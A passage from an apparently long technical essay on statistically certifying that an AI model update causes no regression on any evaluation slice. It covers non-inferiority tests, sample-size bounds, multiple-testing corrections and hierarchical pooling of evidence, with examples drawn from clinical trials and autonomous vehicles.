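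Their solution is to keep the 5% error limit and raise each test's power. To give a harmless change at least an 80% chance of passing all $G$ guardrails, they limit each test's chance of wrongly blocking it to $20\%/G$. For 50 slices that limit is 0.4%, so each slice needs 99.6% power. In a simulation with five independent guardrails, harmless changes passed all five 33% of the time without the correction and 87% with it.

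Spotify requires non-inferiority and also blocks a change if any metric is significantly worse. This second condition catches metrics that are well within a generous tolerance but, with enough data, can be shown to be clearly worse than before. Adding it doesn't weaken the non-inferiority requirement, because it can only block releases that the non-inferiority tests would have allowed.

Schultzberg and colleagues also observe that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail when it would require too large a sample. A developer choosing slices has the same incentive to leave out a small or difficult slice, since this makes the rest easier to certify. Merging that slice with a large one hides its results in an average. Fixing the list in advance stops a developer from dropping a slice after a bad result, but not from leaving it out at the start.

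Zhang and colleagues give a formula for how much data is needed. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each receive a score between 0 and 1 on every input. The difference between their scores then lies between −1 and 1, a range of width $W = 2$. Let $\gamma$ be the slack, the distance between the candidate's true change and the tolerance limit. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, the slack equals the tolerance.

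Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent differences is likely to be from its true value. The probability that it is too high by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2/W^2}$, and the same holds for being too low. To keep false certification below $\alpha$, the developer subtracts a safety margin from the measured change,

$$r = W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

and passes the slice if the result is still within the tolerance. An acceptable slice fails only if its measured change is more than $\gamma - r$ below the true one. If the probability of that is at most $\beta/K$ on each of $K$ slices, the probability that any of them fails is at most $\beta$. Solving for $n$ gives

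$$n \ge \frac{W^2}{2\gamma^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(K/\beta)}\right)^2 .$$

The number of slices $K$ appears only next to $\beta$, the permitted chance of rejecting an acceptable candidate. With a slack of 0.02, a 5% error limit and 80% power, a single slice needs about 45,000 pairs of scores. Fifty slices need about 83,000 pairs each, or 4.2 million in total. Correcting the error limit as well is unnecessary and would raise the requirement to 124,000 pairs per slice. The slack matters much more than the number of slices. Going from 50 slices to 500 increases the requirement per slice by less than a quarter, while halving the slack quadruples it.

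Zhang and colleagues also simulated both release rules, with 512 examples per slice and a tolerance of 0.02. Their harmful candidate was worse by 0.022 on one slice and better by 0.08 on the others. Their acceptable candidate was better by 0.01 on every slice.

| Outcome | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful candidate released, "no significant harm found" | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
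| Harmful candidate released, non-inferiority test on every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Acceptable candidate released, non-inferiority test on every slice | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |

The harmful candidate exceeds the tolerance by only 0.002, so the 99.7% is less alarming than it looks. The low power in the last row is the bigger practical problem. With four times as many examples, the acceptable candidate passed on all 32 slices practically every time. It also passed 96% of the time with the original 512 examples if the slices shared all their underlying randomness, because slices that rise and fall together give a good candidate fewer separate chances to fail. Language slices might share some of that randomness if they all contained translations of the same sentences.

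Low power also makes a certificate weaker evidence that a release is harmless. The 5% limit applies to the chance that a harmful candidate passes, so the share of releases that are harmful can be higher. If half of a developer's candidates were like the harmful one in this simulation and half like the acceptable one, about 10% of the releases tested on 32 slices would be harmful, even though each harmful candidate had only a 2.6% chance of passing.

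### Comparing both versions on the same inputs

Giving both versions the same inputs can reduce the amount of data needed. If $X$ is the candidate's score and $Y$ the incumbent's, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).$$

The covariance is large when both versions do well and badly on the same inputs, as an update and its predecessor usually do. In an artificial example by Zhang and colleagues, nearly all the variation in both scores comes from how hard the input is. The variance of the measured difference is then 201 times as large with separate inputs as with shared ones. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends the paired non-inferiority test to other common measures of classifier performance and to data with several records from the same person.

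When each trial is scored as a success or a failure, only the inputs on which the two versions disagree add to the variance, because the difference is zero on the rest. Suppose the assistant's current and updated versions each fail on 1 request in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, they disagree on about 2 requests in 1,000. If they share four out of five failures, they disagree on 0.4 in 1,000, which cuts the variance to a fifth.

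The formula above doesn't account for this because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the differences, which is −1 to 1 whether the two versions disagree on half of all inputs or on one in 10,000. For a tolerance of 0.5 in 1,000 and an equally good candidate, the formula requires 133 million pairs on each of the 50 slices. A calculation based on the variance and a normal approximation gives about 148,000 pairs per slice if the two versions' failures are unrelated and about 30,000 if they share four out of five failures.

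The smaller figures are rough, especially the last, which rests on about a dozen disagreements. Zhang and colleagues warn that a normal approximation doesn't guarantee the error limit at a given sample size, and they suggest exact tests or bounds that use the variance. Even so, most of the 133 million pairs are needed because the bound is crude rather than because the failures are rare.

Careless grading also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If the grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of answers, a true drop of 3 percentage points in the success rate is measured as a drop of 1.8. With a tolerance of 2 points, the developer will certify this candidate, and collecting more data makes that more certain. In a test for improvement, the same errors would shrink the measured gain, so the developer would have a reason to fix them.

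### An experiment that always kept the incumbent

The digit-recognition experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how severe the shortage of data can be. With about 36 test images per digit, the safety margin $r$ is about 41 percentage points. With a tolerance of three points, the candidate could pass only if it beat the old network's accuracy by about 38 points on every digit. The old network was already right on about 95% of images, so even a perfect network would have failed.

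The researchers made ten attempts, five of them starting from an update they had deliberately spoiled by training it on only half the digits. The procedure kept the existing model all ten times because of the sample size, so the result doesn't show how well the test separates good updates from bad ones.

Bringing the margin below three points would take about 6,658 images per digit. A better test would need far fewer, but still more than Zhang and colleagues had. A candidate that is truly three points worse could have a 33% chance of giving the same answers as the other network on all 36 images of a digit. Bringing that chance below 5% takes identical answers on 99 images. Zhang and colleagues also report no results for updates to language models.

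### Searching for a candidate that passes

Developers usually have several candidates, such as checkpoints from different stages of training and versions with different settings, and a natural approach is to test them all and release one that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 100 candidates, each slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a harmful release in 97.5% of the runs. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The uncorrected figure would usually be lower in practice, because real checkpoints resemble each other, while the simulated candidates were independent.

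The correction comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which presents a general method for choosing a model's settings. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. For each possible threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it keeps the thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis. If the probability of even one false rejection is below the limit, the developer can choose freely among the remaining thresholds, even by looking at the same data again.

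The method can also cover several requirements at once by using a candidate's largest p-value across all of them, as in the intersection-union test. A developer with 20 candidates and 50 slices therefore divides the 5% by 20, not by 1,000. Dividing by 20 raises the number of pairs per slice from 83,000 to about 115,000 in the earlier calculation with a slack of 0.02. The developer can avoid this increase by choosing one candidate on development data, but if that candidate fails, the developer cannot try the next one on the same certification data.

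A developer can also test the candidates in a fixed order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. The developer certifies a bad candidate only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer has to choose the order without looking at the certification data. A poor order doesn't raise the risk of certifying a bad candidate, but testing may stop before it reaches a good one.

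If an update helps most slices and harms one, the developer may be able to create a milder candidate by averaging the old and new networks' weights. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, one part of an update harms one slice out of eight, while the rest helps everywhere. Applying equal fractions of both parts improves the average score by at most 0.019 before the loss on the harmed slice reaches its tolerance. Applying three eighths of the harmful part and all of the rest improves it by 0.067. After certification with 2,048 examples per slice, the average gains were 0.013 with equal fractions and 0.048 with separate ones. They built the example to favour separate fractions, and the digit experiment showed no such advantage. Its blended networks were slightly less accurate on average than the fully retrained one.

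### A long run of updates

These guarantees each cover a single release. If a developer makes 20 updates and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false certification can reach 64%. To keep the total chance at or below 5%, the developer can test each update at the 0.25% level, which again requires about 115,000 pairs per slice instead of 83,000. This assumes fresh test data for every update.

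*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when fresh data are too expensive, as they often are in medicine. Reusing a test set is risky because the developer learns about it from each result and may, even unintentionally, tailor the next update to it. The paper's approach limits this by telling the developer only whether an update passed, but each verdict can still influence what the developer tries next. Over ten updates, there are 1,023 tests the developer might run, depending on the earlier verdicts. A Bonferroni correction for all of them would allow each a false-positive rate of only about 0.005%.

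They recover much of the lost power by passing on the error allowance of each approved update to later ones. This is safe because the aim is to limit the chance of making even one false approval. A correct approval uses up none of the allowance, and after a false one the failure has already happened, so further false approvals don't count against the limit. In their experiments, methods based on this idea approved substantially more good updates than the plain correction and still kept to the error limit.

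Controlling the error rate does not stop small permitted losses from adding up, a problem known in drug trials as biocreep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this problem for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, with a tolerance of five percentage points on each. Every proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next.

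When the simulated regulator compared each proposal only with the version then in use, it approved about nine updates over 200 rounds. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Comparing every proposal with the original version prevented nearly all of this loss. But in another simulation, where the proposals first improved and then alternately declined and recovered, that rule protected only the original level of performance, and later gains were lost. Final sensitivity was 74.9%, against 79.9% when each proposal had to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

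Comparing with every earlier version is therefore the safer rule, though it slows down good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under this rule and 77.1% when the regulator compared only with the latest version. The stricter rule also had a budget for bad approvals, counted over a moving window of 15 rounds. Tests that dropped out of the window freed their share of the budget for new ones. Without such a window, the budget runs down until hardly any update can pass.

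*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that error control of this kind holds only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng, Emerson and Simon found that, even then, their own error-controlling rules could not control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance over time. They suggested, as a possible solution, a comprehensive review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval of the updates in between.

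## The view that slices should share their evidence

The tests in the last section evaluate each slice using only its own trials. A developer with 500 Catalan trials of medical questions therefore has to ignore the results in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, even though an assistant that rarely fails in those languages will probably do well in Catalan too. Advocates of pooling consider this a waste. They would estimate each slice's failure rate partly from the results of other slices, and give those results more weight when the slice has few trials of its own.

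The saving matters most where trials are expensive. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute that can handle evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. At $200 a task, the 1.5 million clean trials needed to certify a bound of 1 in 10,000 on each of 50 slices would cost $300 million.

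### A prior learned from the other slices

The usual model for pooling failure counts is the beta-binomial hierarchical model, which has three levels. At the bottom, slice $s$ has its own failure rate $p_s$, and $n_s$ independent trials produce $r_s$ failures:

$$r_s \sim \text{Binomial}(n_s,\, p_s).$$

The middle level expresses the idea that slices resemble one another. It treats their failure rates as draws from a common beta distribution:

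$$p_s \sim \text{Beta}(\mu\nu,\ (1-\mu)\nu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average failure rate across slices, and $\nu$ measures how alike the slices are. The larger $\nu$ is, the more tightly their failure rates cluster around $\mu$.

Once the slice's own results are in, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

$$\hat p_s = \frac{\nu\mu + r_s}{\nu + n_s} = \frac{\nu}{\nu+n_s}\,\mu + \frac{n_s}{\nu+n_s}\cdot\frac{r_s}{n_s}.$$

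This is a weighted average of the common rate and the slice's observed rate, in which the common rate counts as much as $\nu$ extra trials. Statisticians call the pull towards the common rate shrinkage. It hardly changes the estimate for a slice with many more than $\nu$ trials, but it brings the estimate for a slice with far fewer close to the common rate.

Nobody knows $\mu$ and $\nu$ in advance, so the top level gives both of them priors, and the results from all the slices together update those priors. The average, $\mu$, is the easier one to estimate. With 50 slices, 500 trials on each and an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer sees about 25 failures in all, enough for a rough estimate.

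Learning $\nu$ is much harder, because the only evidence about it is how unevenly the failures fall across slices. With $n$ trials per slice, the number of failures on a slice has variance

$$n\mu(1-\mu)\left(1+\frac{n-1}{\nu+1}\right).$$

In this example the variance is 0.50 if all slices have exactly the same rate, 0.55 if $\nu$ is 5,000 and 0.75 if $\nu$ is 1,000. With only 50 slices, the estimate of the variance has a standard error of about 0.14. The test therefore can't distinguish identical slices from slices with $\nu = 5{,}000$, and can barely distinguish either from slices with $\nu = 1{,}000$. When failures are this rare, the amount of borrowing depends heavily on what the developer assumed about $\nu$ before the test.

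### The same slice with and without pooling

Suppose the developer wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.25% on every slice, and the other slices imply a prior equivalent to 5 failures in 5,000 trials. The table compares this prior with a weaker one that has the same average but is equivalent to only 1 failure in 1,000 trials. The "no pooling" column applies the exact bound to the slice's own data alone.

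| Result on the slice | No pooling | Prior worth 1 in 1,000 | Prior worth 5 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 500: estimate | 0% | 0.07% | 0.09% |
| 0 failures in 500: 95% upper bound | 0.60% | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 2 failures in 500: estimate | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.13% |
| 2 failures in 500: 95% upper bound | 1.25% | 0.42% | 0.22% |

The clean slice misses the 0.25% limit by a wide margin on its own data but passes with either prior, which shows why pooling is attractive.

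Suppose that the slice with two failures really is bad, with a true failure rate of 0.4%, which matches the rate in its own data. The stronger prior pulls the estimate down to 0.13% and the bound to 0.22%, so the slice passes. With this prior, a slice passes if it has three failures or fewer, which happens 86% of the time when the true rate is 0.4%. Even after 5,000 trials on the slice, with failures at the true rate, the estimate would reach only 0.25%.

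The estimated failure rate for the bad slice comes out low because the prior gives such a slice almost no probability. Under a beta distribution equivalent to 5 failures in 5,000 trials, a failure rate of 0.4% or more has a probability of about 1 in 60,000. If slices vary that little, two failures in 500 trials are probably bad luck and the low estimate is right. But a developer tests slices separately because one of them may be an exception.

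The weaker prior offers a better trade-off here. It raises the clean slice's bound only from 0.17% to 0.20%, and the bad slice now passes only if it has no failures, which happens 13% of the time. But a good slice with a failure rate of 0.1% must also have no failures to pass, and that happens only 61% of the time. As the variance calculation showed, the test data hardly help the developer choose between these two priors.

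### Small-area estimation and its use for AI

Survey statisticians have pooled evidence this way for decades. A national survey may reach only a few people in each small town, so statisticians combine each town's answers with a prediction based on other towns, a method called small-area estimation. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) applies this method to AI systems, with task types or kinds of conversation in place of towns.

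Their starting point is a model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. It takes an estimate $z_i$ from each area's own data, with sampling variance $d_i$, and assumes that

$$z_i \sim N(\theta_i,\, d_i), \qquad \theta_i = x_i^\top\beta + v_i, \qquad v_i \sim N(0,\, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the true value for area $i$, $x_i$ holds known facts about the area, $\beta$ says how those facts predict the true value, and $v_i$ is the part they can't predict. The resulting estimate is again a weighted average:

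$$\hat\theta_i = \gamma_i z_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,x_i^\top\beta, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_i}.$$

For example, if a model gets a type of question right 70% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 27 graded answers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If $\sigma$ is 10 points, $\gamma_i$ is 0.56, so slightly more than half the weight goes to the area's own data.

Prediction-powered smoothing first improves $z_i$ with a cheap prediction of the grade, such as a score from another language model, that is available for every item, graded or not. With random sampling in each area, the improved estimate is

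$$z_i = \bar y_i + \lambda\left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{all}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{graded}}\right),$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the average grade in the sample and the two $\bar f_i$ terms are the average prediction over all items and over the graded ones. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy items, the bracket is negative and corrects for it. The factor $\lambda$ comes from the data and shrinks towards zero when the prediction is useless. The method then smooths these improved estimates across areas with the Fay-Herriot model.

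Kawano and colleagues tested this on 9,324 questions of 34 types that Microsoft's model phi-4 had already answered, so they knew its true accuracy on each type. They drew 100 random samples of 932 questions each, about 27 per type. They also varied the easily obtained prediction. A strong one was historical difficulty, the share of earlier models that had answered the question correctly. A weak one was whether a small model specialised in mathematics had answered correctly. The table gives the typical error in percentage points of accuracy.

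| Method | With historical difficulty | With the mathematics model |
|---|---|---|
| Each type's own grades only | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction added, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Prediction added, with $\lambda$ tuned | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Fay-Herriot model on the plain grades | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| The same, with extra sharing inside each benchmark | 5.9 | 7.2 |

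The plain method would need somewhat under twice as many graded questions to reach about the same error as the best result, 5.9 points. That is a useful reduction, but Kawano and colleagues attribute little of it to pooling itself. When they pulled every type towards one common average and used no predictions, the error barely improved. Most of the gain came from using relevant information about each type, above all its average historical difficulty.

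They also used 68,371 user-rated responses to stand in for traffic from a deployed service. They divided the responses into 63 areas, one for each pairing of 21 models with three kinds of conversation. With a tenth of the ratings, the areas with the least precise estimates had 95% intervals averaging 15 points on a 100-point scale. Smoothing cut that average to 7 points. The best form of smoothing depended on what extra information was available, so the paper also provides a way to choose a form using the sample itself. This method ranks the forms by average error over all areas, so a form can rank well even if its estimate for one small area is badly wrong.

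For a no-regression claim, the incumbent's failure rate on a slice is an obvious predictor of the candidate's rate on the same slice. It would probably work very well on most slices, but it would be wrong on any slice where the candidate has regressed, and those are the slices the developer is looking for. Smoothing would pull their estimates towards the incumbent's lower failure rates.

Fay-Herriot models can also go wrong when failures are rare. After 500 clean trials, a slice's own estimate of its failure rate is zero, and so is the variance given by the usual formula. If the model uses that variance, the weight $\gamma_i$ is one, so the model ignores the other slices and estimates a failure rate of exactly zero. *Empirical Uncertain Bayes Methods in Area-level Models* (2015) lists both Fay-Herriot and the binomial-beta model among those often used in practice. The binomial-beta model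 is the better choice here because it works with the counts directly. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be even more valuable for monitoring rare outcomes, but they tested it on accuracies and satisfaction ratings, not on failures of 1 in 1,000.

### HiBayES, HIP-LLM and how much the prior contributes

HiBayES works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by that of failure. It treats each area's log-odds as drawn from a normal distribution around a common mean, and estimates the mean, the spread and each area's log-odds together. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions right, so the odds of a right answer are about six times as high in reasoning as in coding.

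The prior in that example made such a gap extremely unlikely, because it put the spread between areas at around 0.1 in log-odds, or a difference of about 10% in the odds. The 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers were easily enough to outweigh it, but data on rare failures would not be. At an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a spread of 0.1 is equivalent to a prior worth about 100 failures in 100,000 trials, which is twenty times stronger than the prior that hid the bad slice, so a developer who reused this setting for rare failures would be assuming most of the conclusion.

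HiBayES also has a rule for declaring two models equivalent, which would be dangerous to use for a no-regression claim. If the 95% interval for one model lies entirely inside the interval for the other, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two perform equally well. Suppose the incumbent failed 10 times in 10,000 trials and the candidate had no failures in 100. With uniform priors, the incumbent's interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18% and the candidate's from 0% to 2.9%. The first interval lies inside the second, so by this rule the models are equivalent, although the candidate could be more than twenty times worse. The candidate passes more easily the less the developer tests it, a fault that non-inferiority tests are designed to avoid.

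Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, address the uncertainty about priors with a method called HIP-LLM. It uses the beta-binomial model but replaces the single prior on $\mu$ and $\nu$ with a range of priors. This produces a range of answers, which is wide when there is too little data to settle the question. The method pools only within a domain, such as coding or reasoning, and treats different domains as independent. It also weights slices by how often users need them rather than by how many test questions each has.

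Researchers compared HIP-LLM with HiBayES and with models that don't pool evidence across slices, using simulated data for four slices with 100 to 1,000 trials each. The true overall success rate was 58.6%. With correct usage weights, the unpooled model with uniform priors was off by 0.8 percentage points and HiBayES by 1.1. HIP-LLM's errors ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 points. An unpooled model with informative priors was off by only 0.6, but the researchers had centred its priors on the true rates. HiBayES also did slightly worse than the unpooled model with uniform priors when the weights were wrong.

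These differences are small compared with the 90% intervals, which extend about three points either way, so they don't show that pooling does harm. But they also don't support the idea that it reliably helps with small samples. The comparison covered only the overall rate, not the rate on each slice, where pooling should help most.

The same paper contains an example of slices that look alike but produce different results. It groups two reading-comprehension benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H, in its reasoning domain. Three of the four language models in the study scored between 88% and 90% on BoolQ and between 82% and 86% on RACE-H. GPT-4o scored 91% on BoolQ, the best of the four, but only 55% on RACE-H. A developer who had few RACE-H results and borrowed evidence from BoolQ would have badly overestimated GPT-4o's score on RACE-H.

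*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) shows how easily the prior can determine a hierarchical model's result. In the paper's simulations, model B is better than model A on one task out of three, with a success rate of 52.5% instead of 50%, but that task has only 200 questions. A standard resampling method finds no clear difference between the models' average scores, while the hierarchical model correctly finds that B is better. However, the prior for B already had the right answer, an average of 52.5%, and carried as much weight as about 4,000 trials, twenty times the data on that task.

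*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports more encouraging results, using models built with HiBayES. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a method that resamples whole groups of results. This stability is useful when each trial is expensive. But an estimate can be stable because it always stays close to the average, and it may then be inaccurate for an unusual slice.

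### Why a strict error limit removes the gain

The main objection to pooling applies even when the prior is well chosen. If the developer promises that the chance of false certification will stay below 5% whatever the slices' true failure rates are, pooling can't reduce the number of clean trials that any slice needs.

To see why, take any rule that certifies slice $s$ after $n_s$ clean trials there, provided that the other slices have perfect results. Let $p_0$ be the lowest failure rate that the rule must not certify, and suppose that slice $s$ fails at exactly that rate while the other slices are flawless. The other slices will have perfect results no matter how many trials the developer runs on them, so slice $s$ has a clean run, and passes, with probability $(1-p_0)^{n_s}$, just as if the developer had tested it alone. Keeping this probability below 5% therefore takes as many clean trials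 as the slice would need on its own, which is 1,197 for the limit of 0.25%. With only 500 trials, a slice at the limit has a clean run 29% of the time, so no rule that certifies on a clean run of 500 can stay below 5%, however many trials the other slices supply. The stronger prior also allows up to three failures, so a slice at the limit passes 96% of the time with that prior.

Medical statisticians have reached the same conclusion about clinical trials. Researchers now often test several treatments on several diseases in one trial, which leaves few patients in each combination, so they too want to borrow evidence. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, consider outside data that are already known when the new trial begins. A rule that uses such data only determines which results of the new trial count as a success.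 In many common settings, statisticians already know which rule for doing this has the most power for a given error limit, so borrowing can at best reproduce that rule.

Their example is a trial of a cancer drug in 40 children. The drug is of interest only if more than 20% of children respond. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. A test without borrowing requires 13 children to respond. With the usual demand for a 95% posterior probability that the drug works, a model that gives the adult data half weight requires 12, and so does a hierarchical model. A method that adapts the weight to how well the two groups agree requires 11. The binomial distribution gives the consequences:

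| Children who must respond | Chance of success if the true rate is 20% | Chance of success if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (no borrowing) | 4.3% | 42% |
| 12 (half weight or hierarchical model) | 8.8% | 56% |
| 11 (adaptive weight) | 16% | 69% |

Borrowing raises the chance of recognising a useful drug only by accepting weaker evidence, which also raises the chance of approving a useless one. If the statisticians tighten the posterior requirement until this error rate is back below 5%, each of these methods again requires 13 responders, and the adult data make no difference.

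Adaptive methods borrow only when the groups agree, but they have the same problem. A useless drug sometimes produces good results by chance, and those results then agree with the adult data. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues add that a gain is possible if the outside data are also random and come from the same distribution as the new data, but that amounts to running one trial and analysing it as a whole. To meet this condition, an AI developer would already have to know that all slices have the same failure rate.

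### What a developer can promise instead

Supporters of pooling can accept this result and argue that the strict promise is the wrong one. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues themselves call borrowing "extremely useful" and would give up strict control of false approvals to keep it. They cite a draft guideline in which the FDA acknowledged that conventional error control largely or completely removes the benefit of borrowing. The agency did not prohibit such designs and encouraged companies to discuss them with it early. It also accepted epilepsy studies that used past patients as the comparison group, although this can raise the chance of a false approval to 100%.

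One weaker promise is that the bounds will be right on average over slices. If the prior correctly describes how slices vary, then 95% of slices will have failure rates below their 95% bounds. In the phi-4 study by Kawano and colleagues, each method's 95% intervals came close to this standard, containing the true accuracy for 93% to 95% of question types. But these figures are averages over 34 types, and coverage would still be 94% if the intervals always missed the same two types and always covered the rest. With 50 slices, being right for 95% of them leaves two or three with failure rates above their bounds, while a no-regression claim is false if even one slice is worse than its tolerance allows. Being right on average is a reasonable goal for a report that shows developers where to look for problems, but it can't support a claim about every slice.

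A developer can also keep the 5% limit but state which patterns of failure rates it covers. The proof above needed one slice at the forbidden rate and all the others flawless. Suppose the developer can argue that no slice fails more than $c$ times as often as the average of the others. A slice at $p_0$ then implies an average of at least $p_0/c$ elsewhere, so the other slices would tend to show failures too. With $K$ slices, $n$ trials on each and no failures anywhere, the chance of missing the bad slice is at most

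$$e^{-np_0\left(1+(K-1)/c\right)},$$

so each trial on another slice counts as $1/c$ of a trial on this one. With 50 slices, a bound of 1 in 10,000 and $c = 10$, the developer needs about 5,100 clean trials per slice instead of 29,956, or roughly 254,000 in total instead of 1.5 million. With $c = 100$, the number per slice is still about 20,100.

This form of pooling is easier to defend than a hierarchical prior, because its assumption can be stated in one sentence and challenged directly. But the assumption may be false. The assistant that failed on 5 in 1,000 Swahili medicine questions and 0.8 in 1,000 requests elsewhere would satisfy it for $c = 10$ but not for $c = 5$.

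Robust priors are meant to stop the borrowing when a slice turns out to be different. A common kind mixes the prior learned from other slices with a vague one, and each gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the slice's results. How well this works depends on the vague prior. For the slice with 2 failures in 500 trials, a uniform vague prior gives the result a probability of only 0.2%, because most of its probability is spread over much higher failure rates, such as 30% and 70%. The borrowed prior gives the result a probability of 7.7%. If the two priors start with equal weights, the weight on the borrowed prior rises to 97%, and the slice gets a bound of 0.23%, which is almost as misleading as before.

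A vague prior equivalent to 1 failure in 100 trials does much better. It gives the result a probability of 11.6%, the weight on the borrowed prior falls to 40%, and the bound rises to 0.93%. A slice with no failures still gets a bound of 0.25%, compared with 0.60% from its own data alone. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, note that robust priors limit the damage from conflicting data but do not remove trade-offs. Here, a slice at the 0.25% limit still has a 29% chance of showing no failures.

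Choosing more carefully which slices share evidence may also reduce the risk. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by the similarity of their text before fitting a hierarchical model. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced the average error by 4% to 73%. But GPT-4o's results on the two reading benchmarks show that similar tasks can have very different failure rates.

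Kopp-Schneider and colleagues also discuss replacing the fixed 5% with a threshold based on how serious each of the two possible mistakes is. Suppose that releasing a candidate with a bad slice is 20 times as serious as holding back a good one. The developer should then release only if the probability that the slice is bad is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. For the slice with 2 failures in 500, the probability of a rate above 0.25% is 1.7% under the prior worth 5 in 5,000, so the developer releases the candidate. Under the prior worth 1 in 1,000, the probability is 28%, so the developer holds it back. This approach makes the trade-off between the two mistakes explicit, but the decision still depends on how alike the developer believes the slices are.

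### When a clean record lowers confidence

In the beta-binomial model, clean results on one slice raise confidence in the others, but this isn't always right. Peter Popov, who co-wrote HIP-LLM, has modelled the safety of autonomous vehicles with a separate accident rate for each driving condition. In such a model, accident-free driving can lower confidence in the vehicle.

For example, suppose an update changes how readily a car brakes for possible obstacles, and engineers think it equally likely that the car now brakes too readily or too reluctantly. If it brakes too readily, it has 4 accidents per million miles on motorways, where other cars run into it, and 1 in cities. If it brakes too reluctantly, it has 1 on motorways and 4 in cities. The engineers therefore expect 2.5 accidents per million miles in each setting.

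The car then drives 500,000 motorway miles without an accident. The chance of this is 14% if it brakes too readily and 61% if it brakes too reluctantly, so the probability that it brakes too reluctantly rises from 50% to 82%. The expected accident rate in cities rises from 2.5 to about 3.5 per million miles. If customers do 80% of their driving in cities, the expected overall rate rises from 2.5 to 3.1, even though the car had no accidents on the motorway.

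This can't happen if the test miles have the same mix of conditions as real use, because accident-free driving then never raises the expected overall rate, whatever the prior. But fleets often collect their test miles where driving is easy, and a single accident rate for all conditions hides the problem.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain in high wind at night. New evidence changes only the estimates for the situations it may have come from, and the method then combines the estimates according to how often each situation arises. When they applied it to a system that detects people and vehicles in road images, it revealed situations where the system performed poorly and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden. However, each situation needs its own evidence, which pooling was supposed to avoid, and three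 conditions with two values each already make eight situations.

An assistant can have the same kind of trade-off if an update changes how willing it is to answer. If tests find no failures on slices where the typical failure is refusing a harmless question, the assistant may now refuse less often in general. That would be a reason to test it more, not less, on slices where the typical failure is answering a dangerous question.

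## The view that the previous version's record should count

An update usually replaces a version with a long record in service, and a developer can use that record as evidence too. Lorenzo Strigini points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the pessimists' figure of hundreds of millions of test miles applies to someone whose only evidence is how far the car has driven without an accident. Strigini and Bev Littlewood, who made the pessimistic case in 1993, have since worked with Kizito Salako, Xingyu Zhao and others on adding more evidence. They want the previous version's record to count as evidence for the update whenever the developer can argue that the change made the system no worse.

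Engineers and regulators already use informal versions of this argument. In a "proven in use" argument, a long clean record in one setting supports using the system in a similar one. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the old one. The FDA has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that nobody had worked out formally what such arguments imply.

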